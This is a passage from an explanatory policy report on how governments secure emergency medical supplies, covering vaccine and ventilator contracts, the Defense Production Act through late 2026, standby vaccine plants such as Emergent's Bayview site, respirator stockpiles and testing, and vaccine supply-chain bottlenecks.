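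Technology transfer lets a rival with spare factory space make a product it did not invent. The inventor has to share trade secrets, and the rival has to clear its plant of its own products, so both usually want the government to pay. In March 2021 the US government announced that the drug company Merck, whose own COVID-19 vaccines had failed, would help make Johnson & Johnson's. The government offered Merck up to $269 million to adapt its plants. According to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, those plants were not yet running that month and would not contribute to the first 100 million doses. A transfer that starts after a vaccine is authorized comes too late to help with the worst of the shortage.

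| Tool | Who loses if the product fails | Who loses if demand ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum order | Manufacturer | Government, up to the guaranteed amount | The N95 plant above |
| Promise to buy once authorized | Manufacturer | Government | Pfizer's vaccine |
| Payment for production during trials | Government | Government | Sanofi's vaccine |
| Government-paid equipment | Government for the machines, manufacturer for labor and materials | The same | 3M's added N95 lines |
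| Liability protection | Injured people, with limited compensation | No effect | PREP Act |
| Technology transfer | Whoever paid to convert the plant | The same | Merck and Johnson & Johnson |

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, used most of these tools at once. GAO reports that the government awarded six vaccine companies an estimated $12.8 billion between March and November 2020. The money paid for development and an initial 600 million doses, 100 million from each company.

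| Company | Main order | Value | Doses | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | May 2020 | Up to $1.2 billion | 100 million at first, 300 million in all | Never |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | 100 million | December 11, 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | July 31, 2020 | About $2 billion | 100 million | Never |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5, 2020 | About $1 billion | 100 million | February 27, 2021 |
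| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.5 billion | 100 million | December 18, 2020 |

The government bought from six companies because it expected some of them to fail. If each vaccine had a 50% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, six candidates would give a 98% chance of at least one success and an 89% chance of at least two. The actual chances were somewhat lower, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein and could have failed for the same reason. Three had US authorization within a year of the first awards. The initial orders for those three were enough to vaccinate about 200 million people, since Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose.

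Pfizer and Sanofi had different contracts. Pfizer took no federal money for development and agreed to a fixed price of $19.50 a dose, which the government would pay only for authorized vaccine. If the trial had failed, Pfizer would have lost what it had spent. Sanofi and its partner GSK received $2 billion for clinical trials and large-scale manufacturing, and the US health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* describes the resulting doses as government property. When the first version of their vaccine gave a weak immune response in older people, taxpayers bore much of the loss.

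Pfizer's contract would have cost the government less if the vaccine had failed, but it gave officials less information. The other five companies let federal staff into their plants, where they could see problems as they arose. Pfizer did not, and in late 2020 it halved its production target for the year. Access to factories is worth paying for because governments need to know about such cuts early when planning who gets the first doses.

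Contracts also included options, which gave the government the right to buy more doses later at a set price. A Department of Defense contract amendment (2021) records one such purchase from Moderna, of 20 million doses at $16.50 each. Options suit products with uncertain demand because the buyer can decide on the full quantity later.

Delivering vaccines requires containers and needles, and the Congressional Research Service lists contracts for these supplies totaling about $950 million. Corning, a glass company, received $204 million to add capacity for 164 million vials a year. At ten doses a vial, as Moderna used, that is enough for 1.6 billion doses, or about 12 cents of investment for each dose of yearly capacity. A less successful contract gave ApiJect $138 million for a new kind of prefilled syringe, including 100 million syringes by the end of 2020, but the vaccine makers shipped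 their products in ordinary vials. The ApiJect contract still seems worth its price as protection against a shortage of glass.

The whole program was also cheap compared with the damage it aimed to prevent. If the pandemic was reducing the output of a $21 trillion economy by 3.5%, the loss was about $2 billion a day. Getting vaccines a week earlier would have avoided enough losses to cover the program's $12.8 billion cost, even without counting lives saved.

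### The ventilators

The US government ordered ventilators with the same urgency. In March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy were running out of them, and New York's governor said his state alone needed 30,000 more. Within weeks, the federal health department had ordered about 190,000 for some $3 billion. Three of the largest contracts had very different outcomes.

| Supplier | Order in 2020 | Value | Units ordered | Price per unit | Delivered |
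|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | April 8 | $489 million | 30,000 | $16,300 | All, by about September 1 |
| Philips | April 8 | $647 million | 43,000 | $15,000 | 12,300, then canceled |
| General Electric and Ford | April 16 | $336 million | 50,000 | $6,700 | All, by about the end of August |

General Motors began working with Ventec, a small company with an approved design, around March 20, and shipped the first machines from an electronics plant in Indiana four weeks later. Over the following months, output averaged about 30 times Ventec's pre-pandemic rate. The four-week start is the best evidence that a 30-day lead time is possible for a product new to the factory, given a finished design, an available building and a manufacturer that can quickly find hundreds of parts. Reaching full output took longer, and the contract called for only about 6,100 machines by June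 1, a fifth of the order.

By then the country needed far fewer ventilators than planners had feared. Lockdowns slowed the epidemic, and doctors learned to treat many patients with high-flow oxygen instead. At the start of September the national stockpile held about 120,000 ventilators, and the health department canceled the remaining 30,700 from Philips, which would have cost about $460 million at the contract price. Philips had expanded its factories to fill the order, so it bore part of the loss and had to lower its profit forecast. That may make companies more reluctant to expand the next time a government asks.

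The price was harder to defend than the quantity. Under an earlier contract, Philips had agreed to supply the stockpile with a similar model at about $3,300 per unit. A House subcommittee concluded in July 2020 that the government had overpaid by as much as $500 million. Philips replied that the newer machines were a different model with different accessories. Either way, a government that negotiates during a shortage has little bargaining power.

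The ventilator order should be judged partly by what a buyer knew in late March, when there was good reason to fear that a shortage would lead to tens of thousands of deaths. But ventilators help only if the disease attacks the lungs in a particular way, doctors treat it with intubation, and hospitals have enough trained staff to run them. Demand for respirators depends on far fewer assumptions. After an attack with an unfamiliar pathogen, a government should therefore be more willing to guarantee a large order for respirators than for any one treatment, and should buy treatments in stages.

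### Taiwan's machines

Taiwan's government removed both the investment risk and the demand risk for its mask makers. It bought the machines and installed them at existing manufacturers. From the end of January 2020 it also bought the whole island's output, so manufacturers did not have to guess how long the epidemic would last. It rationed the masks through pharmacies at about 17 US cents each. It did not let the makers sell freely again until June, and it still bought part of their output after that.

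Taiwan's contract was cheap for surgical masks. Each machine cost $93,000, less than the value of six days' output at the ration price, while 3M's respirator expansion cost $126 million, about the value of 145 days' output at $1 a mask. A government can use the same kind of contract for N95s but should expect to risk far more money for each mask.

Taiwan's government could also requisition the masks. The Defense Production Act, the law the United States now relies on most in industrial emergencies, once included a general power to requisition goods.

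### The Defense Production Act

Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Congress passed the act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, so that the military could replenish its forces quickly. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages. The government can therefore use the act to get supplies such as ventilators first, but not to set their price.

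Title I covers priority orders, also called rated orders. A company that receives one must accept it, with narrow exceptions, and schedule it ahead of unrated orders. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain. Willful refusal is a crime. The act shields a company from claims for damages if a rated order delays its other customers' orders.

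Title III lets the government fund manufacturing capacity by making loans, guaranteeing private loans, subsidizing equipment or committing to buy the output. These are the same tools as in the N95 example, with a standing legal basis and a dedicated fund. Title VII, among other things, lets competing firms make voluntary agreements, under government supervision, to share information and divide up work. Antitrust law might otherwise forbid these agreements.

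The Defense Department uses the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of orders a year, but the act had never played such a visible part in a health emergency as it did in 2020. The National Defense University's *Pandemic Industrial Response* (2021) wrongly describes that as the first use of the act since the Korean War. On March 27, 2020, President Donald Trump directed the health department to use the act to make General Motors accept ventilator orders, though the company had already been working with Ventec for a week. *Pandemic Industrial Response* found that this was a pattern, and that industry was annoyed when the government told the public it had ordered steps that companies were already taking.

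Ratings were more useful further down the supply chain. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examines how federal agencies tried to ease vaccine manufacturing problems, including by requiring contractors to prioritize vaccine supplies. The agencies had rated 18 supply contracts by December 2020. In February 2021, the Biden administration added priority for the pumps and filters that Pfizer needed. A shortage of a few such items can delay millions of doses, and prioritizing them disrupts other buyers relatively little.

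Capacity funding took longer to produce results. In April 2020 the Defense Department awarded $133 million to 3M, Honeywell and O&M Halyard, which expected to make 39 million more N95s over the next 90 days, or between two and three for each of RAND's 16 million vital workers. 3M's larger expansion took five months to begin delivering. The department also spent much of its first $1 billion in pandemic money on military suppliers, including makers of jet engine parts. Congress provided another $10 billion in March 2021, a year after the shortages began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

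The voluntary agreement for pandemic supplies took effect on August 17, 2020, more than five months after the declaration of a national emergency. In RAND's fast scenario, half the vital workforce would have been infected long before then. Such agreements last at most five years, so the government has to keep renewing them to have them ready.

### Do priority orders harm other patients?

A rating changes who gets a factory's output but does not increase that output. If a plant can fill 10 million vials a month and a rated vaccine order takes 6 million, all other customers share the remaining 4 million. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned doctors that it would run short of Tepezza, then the only approved US drug for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten a patient's sight. Its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had canceled production slots to make room for rated vaccine orders. Supply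 resumed the following spring.

Defenders of the act can reply that someone always goes without when capacity is short, and that without ratings the capacity would go to whoever ordered first or paid most. This is a good argument in a case like Tepezza, which had a few thousand patients, because COVID-19 vaccines protected tens of millions of people. It is weaker for insulin or cancer drugs, whose patients could die within weeks or months of losing them. Officials would need to know what else a plant makes before they rate an order there. They could then leave some slots for drugs without a substitute and use capacity funding to add filling lines elsewhere.

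The case for priority orders would be stronger in a much deadlier epidemic, because losing the workers who keep hospitals and power plants running would also harm the patients whose supplies those orders delay. Mistakes would do more harm too, because more priority orders would compete for the same plants, and the ratings wouldn't help manufacturers choose among orders if every order had priority.

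### The law in late 2026

Most of the act's powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them at least 53 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026, until Congress extended them in a stopgap funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft text for that law, sets the new expiry date at December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the most likely outcome was another stopgap lasting until February or March. That stopgap could include another short extension of the act.

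In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the powers to 2031 and put more emphasis on public health in the DPA's definition of national defense. It would also raise the limit on uncommitted money in the DPA fund from $750 million to $2 billion. The current limit is slightly less than the $800 million that RAND budgets for 16 million elastomeric respirators. The Senate had no matching bill when the Congressional Research Service published its report in August.

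The bill would also restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This restriction would not have slowed the response in 2020, because the health department declared an emergency on January 31, eight weeks before the General Motors order. But it could prevent a government from using priority orders to prepare for an attack, for example by having steel molds for respirators made in advance.

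Critics would welcome tighter limits on the Defense Production Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Recent uses give some support to this criticism. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of the act's capacity funding for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later Trump invoked the act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Medical goods have to compete with such projects for money and attention. The Defense Department's 2027 budget request includes about $30 billion for the act, and the largest items the Congressional Research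 Service singles out are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions.

If an attack came during a lapse, Congress could restore the powers within days, as it did with other emergency laws in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire and so would remain in force in the meantime, including those on voluntary agreements and protection from damages claims. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but they could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carried a rating. If a government had signed such contracts with respirator and filter makers before the lapse, its orders would probably still take priority.

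## Standby factories and stockpiles

A priority rating puts the government's order first, but the factory still needs time to fill it. A government that wants the goods sooner has to spend money before an attack. It can store finished goods, or the machines and parts that take longest to obtain. It can also pay for a plant that normally makes other products and can switch in an emergency, or for one that stands idle until an emergency.

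| | Readiness time | Cost per year | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished stock | Days, plus about a week for distribution | $56 million to $144 million for 16 million elastomeric respirators | Goods expire, or nobody replaces them after use |
| Stored machines and parts | Weeks | About $3 million for the molds to make those respirators | One missing material stops production |
| Plant in regular use | Weeks for a similar product, six to 12 months for a different vaccine | About €160 million to reserve up to 325 million vaccine doses a year in the EU | Regular customers lose their supply |
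| Idle plant | A few months in theory, more than a year in one US case | $30 million to $60 million for a US vaccine plant | Budgets shrink and staff lack practice |

The products differ, so the costs don't rank the four methods. Their records differ too, and idle plants have the worst.

### The American standby vaccine plants

After the 2009 influenza vaccine arrived too late, the US health department set up three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing in 2012. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, and Texas A&M University ran another in College Station. The third, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, belonged to Novartis and later to CSL Seqirus. The program aimed to produce at least 50 million finished doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. That target was a sensible size, because it would give each of the 16 million workers RAND counts as vital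 three doses by about day 120.

The government spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training, and the operators added about $205 million. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the agency in charge, expected drug companies to rent the plants between emergencies, which would keep the staff in practice. Few companies did, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). They feared that the government would push them out in a crisis, and the plants had no history of making approved products. In 2018 a government review found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

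Without outside customers, the sites depended on BARDA for work. Keeping one plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, according to BARDA and one of the sites. Before the pandemic, BARDA's production orders averaged about $4 million a year for the whole program. BARDA asked for more money, but the health department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 didn't include it. BARDA officials told GAO that they avoided declaring sites ready because BARDA would then have owed fees it couldn't pay.

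In 2020 and 2021 BARDA spent $779 million to reserve capacity at Emergent and Texas A&M. Keeping those two plants ready for the previous eight years would have cost between $480 million and $960 million. Some of the pandemic spending would have been necessary anyway, but the government saved little by neglecting the plants, and none of the sites met the surge goal.

Texas A&M disagrees with this verdict, at least for its own site. Texas A&M CIADM calls the decision to create the center "an important success" and notes that the government turned to it in 2020. The center provided capacity for two COVID-19 vaccine candidates. But BARDA's audits found inconsistent records at its main subcontractor, and officials at the sites could not tell whether any of their ingredients were used in vaccines that people received.

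### Emergent's Bayview plant

Most of the reservation money went to Emergent, whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make the bulk ingredient for two vaccines. The government awarded the company $628 million on May 24, 2020. In July, Johnson & Johnson signed a $482 million manufacturing agreement with Emergent, and AstraZeneca signed one worth $174 million.

Officials already had reason to doubt the plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from Congress's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes an April 2020 inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Inspectors found that employees lacked training for their tasks and that the plant did too little to keep products apart. BARDA's reviewers found failures in the quality system that same month. In June the Emergent executive responsible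 for manufacturing, who had been warning the company's leaders for years, wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement".

Emergent started its first commercial batches in late July, two months after the award. In October and November it aborted or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because of microbial contamination. A team from AstraZeneca concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In March 2021 Emergent told the government that it had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, and production stopped from April to July. FDA did not clear any Bayview doses for use in the United States until June 2021, more than a year after the award.

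Emergent's plant lost ingredients for about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021, and another 60 million doses expired in quarantine. It lost 90 million more after production resumed. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) adds another 135 million, for a total of about 525 million. FDA eventually released 180 million doses made before the shutdown, so nearly three doses were lost for each of those released. The government paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract in November 2021.

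An Emergent spokesperson said the company had been "open and forthcoming" with regulators and Congress, according to WEIS Radio's *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*, but documents obtained by congressional investigators suggest otherwise. Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags marking containers with possible quality problems, and a consultant wrote that they did so to avoid drawing inspectors' attention. The investigators worked for Democrats examining a Trump administration contract, so they had a political motive. But regulators from the European Union, Canada and South Africa also found in early 2022 that the plant did not meet their standards.

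Lack of regular work explains part of the failure. BARDA officials told GAO that a plant in steady commercial production would already have had tested quality systems, while these sites had to create theirs during the emergency. Emergent also hired many temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience. Managers had known about the weaknesses for years and left them in place, so money alone would not have solved the problem. A standby contract should therefore pay for proof of output, such as one full-scale batch a year that passes inspection, not just reserved space.

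### Plants that stay in use

BARDA has replaced the centers with BioMaP, a consortium of companies. The plan relies more on large manufacturers, whose ordinary business keeps their staff trained. The goal was to produce enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a threat, the same deadline RAND assumes. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BARDA also planned exercises, probably every year, to check that suppliers could respond.

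Citeline's *Consortium Costs Debated As BARDA, Industry Discuss Plans For Next Pandemic Response* describes two objections from manufacturers. They wanted to know who would pay to keep capacity ready, and what would happen to commercial work that the government interrupted. BARDA replied to the second objection that the Defense Production Act already lets the government displace customers at any plant. That is true, but customers will still expect more interruptions at a plant with a standing emergency contract, and may want a discount for the risk.

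When GAO reviewed the plan in 2023, BioMaP still had no dedicated funding, and BARDA had half the contracting staff it needed. In May 2026, the *IBMSC Summit Program* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, listed surge capacity, long-term purchase agreements and upkeep of a "warm base" as discussion topics. A warm base is a factory that runs at a low level so that it can expand quickly.

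The European Union has gone further with contracts. In June 2023 the European Commission signed agreements with Pfizer, HIPRA, CZ Vaccines and Bilthoven Biologicals under its EU FAB program. The companies reserve capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, and the program's budget is about €160 million a year, or 49 euro cents per dose of yearly capacity. An American center that met the goal of 50 million doses in four months would have been producing at a rate of 150 million a year, so upkeep of $30 million to $60 million works out to 20 to 40 cents per dose. The European price is somewhat higher, but it pays for plants with experienced workers.

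At the full rate, the four companies could make one dose for each of 16 million vital workers in 18 days, but making one for each of the EU's 450 million people would take almost 17 months. The reserved capacity is split among several vaccine technologies, and only one of them may suit the pathogen.

Holly Springs has the most encouraging record of the three US sites, although it left the American program in 2018 and played no part in its COVID-19 response. The plant makes influenza vaccine every year for paying customers, so in 2024 the government could turn to its operator, CSL Seqirus, for about 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine without first training a new workforce. This approach works well when the emergency product resembles the everyday one, but it would help much less against a pathogen that needs a different kind of vaccine.

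### Mask machines and mask makers

Storing mask-making machines can be good value. 3M restarted its idle assembly lines within days in 2020. The government had considered buying a similar line, and in 2015 the health department gave the manufacturer Halyard Health a contract worth about $1.7 million to design one that could make 1.5 million N95s a day. Halyard delivered the plans in 2018, but the department did not order the line.

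That single line could have made more N95s than all of 3M's US plants did in March 2020. But it would have needed the output of about four melt-blown fabric lines, and those were already scarce. So a government that stores an assembly machine should also store fabric or reserve the capacity to make it.

BARDA is trying a version of this for drugs. In August 2026, it issued a request for proposals, *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities*, for companies to hold stocks of active ingredients for emergency medicines. Under such an arrangement, the supplier can sell the oldest material to its regular customers and replace it, so less goes to waste. The ingredients still have to be made into pills or filled into vials before use.

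The American mask production lines of 2020 could have become a large reserve of machines and trained workers, but their owners could not afford to keep them running. DemeTech, a Florida maker of surgical sutures, hired about 1,500 people to make masks and laid off nearly all of them in 2021. Honeywell, which had received federal money to expand, cut several hundred jobs that year at its N95 plant in Rhode Island. Manufacturers complained that imported masks were selling for less than their own materials cost. Congress later withdrew money for keeping protective equipment factories on standby, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

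Many machines seem to have survived, since the industry says it could still more than triple N95 output. Their operators have presumably found other jobs, so restarting the machines would mean hiring and training workers, which slowed manufacturers in 2020.

### The Strategic National Stockpile

In 2006 the US government bought 104 million N95s for the Strategic National Stockpile. Planners later estimated that health workers alone would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a severe influenza pandemic, so the purchase covered 3 to 6% of that need. During the mild pandemic of 2009 the government released 75% of the stockpile's N95s, according to Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (2017). Some hospitals received models their staff had not trained with or tried on in a fit test.

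The government had not rebuilt the supply by March 2020, when the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95s, fewer than one for each of RAND's vital workers. Another 5 million had expired. In 2022 the stockpile held 540 million, 45 times the usable supply in March 2020. At one a day each, that would last 50 million essential workers less than 11 days, or 16 million workers 34 days.

If American manufacturers added the 150 million N95s they might make by day 79, each of the 16 million workers would have about 43. At one mask per shift, people working five days a week would need 56 by then, so each mask would have to last about 1.3 shifts. This is far better than in 2020, but the calculation assumes that the 2022 stock still exists and works.

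Both assumptions are doubtful. N95s typically have a shelf life of five years, so masks made in 2020 and 2021 expired in 2025 and 2026. Many states have started throwing out the masks they bought during the pandemic, because they are expiring and storage costs money. Replacing 540 million N95s every five years at $1 each would cost $108 million a year.

The health and homeland security departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, enough for one in six of the workers RAND classes as vital. It is unclear where these respirators are now. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* estimates that national stockpiles hold 440,000, and public information about the Strategic National Stockpile doesn't show whether it holds any.

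Getting goods out of the stockpile could also take too long. States have to request supplies, and each state then decides who receives them. In the RAND report, Patel and colleagues suggest that Congress or the president may need to reserve equipment for vital workers, or create a separate federal stockpile to distribute it without waiting for requests. They also suggest requiring hospitals to keep a 100-day supply of respirators.

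### Testing old respirators

A respirator may still work after its expiry date, but the manufacturer no longer promises that it will protect the wearer. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes the method NIOSH published in November 2026 for checking old stock. Managers draw 40 respirators at random from each production lot, from different pallets and boxes. As they do, they look for heavy dust, crushed packaging, chemicals stored nearby and exposure to light.

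A laboratory then measures the breathing resistance of each one at an airflow of 85 liters a minute. The resistance has to stay below 35 millimeters of water pressure for breathing in and 25 for breathing out. The filtration test has to come last because it uses a salt compound. The filter may let through no more than 5% of the particles.

Forty is a small sample, but it detects bad lots well. If 20% of a lot were defective, the chance that all 40 would pass is about one in 7,500. If 7.2% were defective, the chance is 5%:

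(1 − 0.072)^40 ≈ 0.05

If all 40 sampled respirators pass, a manager can be about 95% confident that no more than 7% of the lot is defective. This is good enough to release the masks when the alternative is no mask, though a hospital with other choices might want more certainty. The tests don't cover the straps or the seal against the face. In 2020 some local authorities received masks with rotten elastic from the national stockpile, a defect a worker would notice only when putting one on.

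Testing uses up very little of the stock. If each lot contained 100,000 respirators, testing every lot in the stockpile of 540 million would use up 216,000 respirators, or 0.04%. If the results let managers keep N95s for seven years instead of five, replacement costs would fall from $108 million a year to $77 million.

### The cost of covering 16 million workers

RAND's figure of $800 million for 16 million elastomeric respirators is based on a rush order. Patel and colleagues estimate that they would cost $400 million if the government bought them over several years at $25 each. Neither figure includes storage or replacement.

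If the government pays $25 per respirator and $10 per new set of filters, and facepieces last ten years and filters five, each worker's respirator costs $35 over a decade. That comes to $560 million for the whole workforce, or $56 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists gives a similar figure of about $3 per worker per year. RAND's range of shelf lives also includes five years for facepieces and two for filters. Each worker would then need two respirators and four extra sets of filters over a decade, which would cost $90 per worker and $1.44 billion in total, or $144 million a year.

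The main alternatives are a stock of N95s, a set of stored molds, and support for N95 factories. The roughly 280 steel molds needed to meet RAND's 79-day deadline would cost about $28 million, at an assumed $100,000 each. The government could support N95 factories by covering the extra price of American-made masks. If the difference were 20 cents a mask, covering it for routine US demand of 450 million masks a year would cost $90 million a year.

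| Preparation | Cost over ten years if no attack comes | Supply by day 44 | Supply by day 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million elastomerics | $0.56 to $1.44 billion | One for every worker | One for every worker |
| 2.1 billion N95s, replaced once | $4.2 billion | One per worker per day | One per worker per day |
| Molds for elastomerics | About $0.03 billion | One for every 12 workers | One for every worker |
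| Price support for American N95s | $0.9 billion | About four masks per worker | Nearly ten masks per worker |

The molds are by far the cheapest preparation. They could be enough if an epidemic starts with one infected worker, provided there are also presses, materials and staff, and the lead time is no more than 30 days. If the epidemic starts with 1,000 infected workers, most of the respirators would still have to come from a stockpile. The price support is a weak way to protect vital workers, though it would also supply the rest of the country.

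Elastomerics also need only about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s. Employers could keep one at the workplace for each vital worker, which would avoid the week that distribution might take. The Federation of American Scientists proposes making these workplace stockpiles a condition of federal emergency preparedness grants. Employers who don't want to store respirators could instead buy options from manufacturers that can raise output quickly. The options would pay for spare capacity, but workers would have no protection until the respirators arrived.

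Whether the stock is worth $56 million a year depends on how likely a severe pandemic is. The Federation cites estimates, extrapolated from history, that the chance is 4 to 11% or more over 20 years. The stock would cost about $1.1 billion over that time, or $10 billion to $28 billion for each pandemic in which it proved useful. If such a pandemic cost the economy $2 billion a day, as COVID-19 may have done, the stock would pay for itself by preventing 5 to 14 days of losses, even without counting lives saved or the added risk of an attack.

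### Steady orders or a large stock?

Patel and colleagues think that surge capacity for respirators could be built in five to ten years, and that steady purchases are the best way to keep it reliable. They expect the government to place these orders, because private buyers are unlikely to use the full capacity. The history of Bayview and of the mask makers supports their view. A factory with regular orders keeps its staff, suppliers and regulatory approval, and its customers find out if quality slips.

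Regularly replacing 16 million elastomeric respirators would sustain only a small industry, however. If each lasts ten years, the government would buy 1.6 million a year, or about 4,400 a day. This would add roughly 20 to 55% to normal US sales, but it is only about half a percent of the 0.8 million a day that factories would have to reach in RAND's scenario. Steady orders can keep a few manufacturers competent, but most of the protection comes from the stockpile itself. Steady orders do more to sustain N95 production, because workers throw N95s away and routine demand already equals almost a third of the industry's claimed surge output.

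In *We Must Push for Sustained Support of Domestic PPE Production & Procurement*, ISEA, the safety equipment industry's trade association, asks the government for both warm manufacturing contracts and replenished stockpiles. It argues that companies that made protective equipment before the pandemic are the best partners because they already have customers, distribution networks and a record of quality. ISEA's members would receive the money, but the slow start of most newcomers in 2020 supports the argument. Manufacturers also have good reason to want firm contracts. In 2009, hospitals that could not get full deliveries placed the same order with several suppliers, so manufacturers could not tell how much of the demand was real or how many orders would later be canceled.

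A single very large purchase could harm the industry it is meant to support. If the government bought 16 million elastomerics in one year, manufacturers would expand to fill the order and then have almost no replacements to sell for several years. The government would also be committed to one design. If it had bought 16 million in 2019, nearly all would have lacked source control. A stockpile that nobody has used for years is also easy to cut from a budget. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) sets out what the health department thinks it needs for drugs, vaccines and devices, but according to its covering letter, the document does not replace the amounts in the president's budget.

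A more serious drawback of buying slowly is that, at 1.6 million respirators a year, most vital workers would have none for the first five years. Buying 3.2 million a year would cover all of them in five years, for $80 million a year plus the cost of filters. To avoid a sudden drop in orders after that, the government could sell its oldest respirators to factories and paint shops, which would wear them out before they expired, and put the money toward new ones.

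## Supply chains, export bans and absent workers

A standby factory still needs materials from other companies and staff who come to work. In early 2021, production managers said that getting materials was the most critical problem in making COVID-19 vaccines, according to BioPharm International's *Supply Chain Challenges Creating Hurdles to COVID-19 Vaccine Production* (2021).

### The scarcest input

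If a product needs several inputs and none can replace another, then

output = the smallest value of (supply of an input / amount needed per unit)

Suppose a vaccine plant gets enough nutrients each month to grow cells for 12 million doses, enough filters for 15 million and enough vials for 20 million. But it gets only three of the large plastic bags in which the cells grow, and each bag yields a million doses, so the plant can make only 3 million. Doubling the supply of vials wouldn't change that. Each extra bag would add a million doses until the plant had 12 bags, when nutrients would become the limit.

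The Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, describes COVID-19 vaccine production as moving from one bottleneck to the next. A vaccine needs more than 100 components, and a plant that lacks one may have to scrap a batch weeks into production, according to *Towards Vaccinating The World* (2021), a background paper for a summit of manufacturers and health agencies. If each of 100 components independently had a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all of them arriving on time would be only 37%. If each had a 99.9% chance, it would be 90%.

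Manufacturers protect themselves by keeping spare stock, but they make a shortage worse if they all build up stock at once. Suppose plants use 1,000 bags a month and suppliers can make 1,200. If the plants add three months' stock over the next four months, they order 1,750 bags a month. Orders then exceed what suppliers can make by nearly half, even though vaccine production hasn't increased.

### What ran short in 2020 and 2021

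Most new vaccine plants grow cells in single-use bags so they don't have to clean steel tanks between batches. A few large companies, mostly American and German, supply the bags. Spencer's *The Single-use Bioprocessing Bottleneck & Looking Ahead* reports that the market had been under strain since 2018. Several suppliers expanded capacity by 50% in 2020 and planned to expand it by another 50% in 2021, but supply still fell short. In May 2021 an executive at ABEC, an American supplier, said its own lead time was 16 to 18 weeks and many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months, according to Bown's *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (2022). Novavax almost ran out of bags at one factory, according to *Shortage of plastic growbags threatens global vaccine supply* in Becker's Hospital Review.

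Plants could not easily switch suppliers because bags are not standardized and regulators have to approve changes. Returning to steel tanks takes six to 12 months. AstraZeneca made the problem worse by using the same equipment in all 20 plants that made its vaccine. This helped keep the product consistent but made all the plants depend on the same suppliers. The bags also need sterilizing, usually with gamma rays from radioactive cobalt, which was also scarce.

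The same companies make most sterile filters, and delivery times for the filters rose from two or three months to between nine and 12 months. A plant can sometimes replace one common type of filter with a centrifuge and a different filter, but redesigning and retesting the process takes three to six months.

The bag and filter shortages ended partly because companies expanded and partly because demand fell. Smaller suppliers also entered the market and grew, according to BPSA (2023), the trade association for single-use equipment. BioPlan Associates, a consulting firm, attributes part of the surge in sales to stockpiling and to supplies for vaccines that never reached the market.

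Glass vials were less of a problem than feared, because manufacturers already served a large everyday market and had room to absorb the extra demand. They were making 16 to 18 billion vials a year, and COVID-19 vaccines needed at most 2.8 billion, about a sixth of that. They had also begun to expand early, some with government money.

Lipids, the fats that carry mRNA into cells, had no such market. Only a few plants in the world could make the most specialized kind, which takes many chemical steps, according to the National Academies' *Globally Resilient Supply Chains for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (2022). But a dose of Pfizer's vaccine contains only about 0.43 milligrams of this lipid, so the 3 billion doses made by the end of 2021 needed about 1.3 tonnes. Chemical companies could therefore add capacity fairly quickly. In February 2021 the German company Evonik announced that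 it would make lipids for the vaccine, and it delivered the first batches in April.

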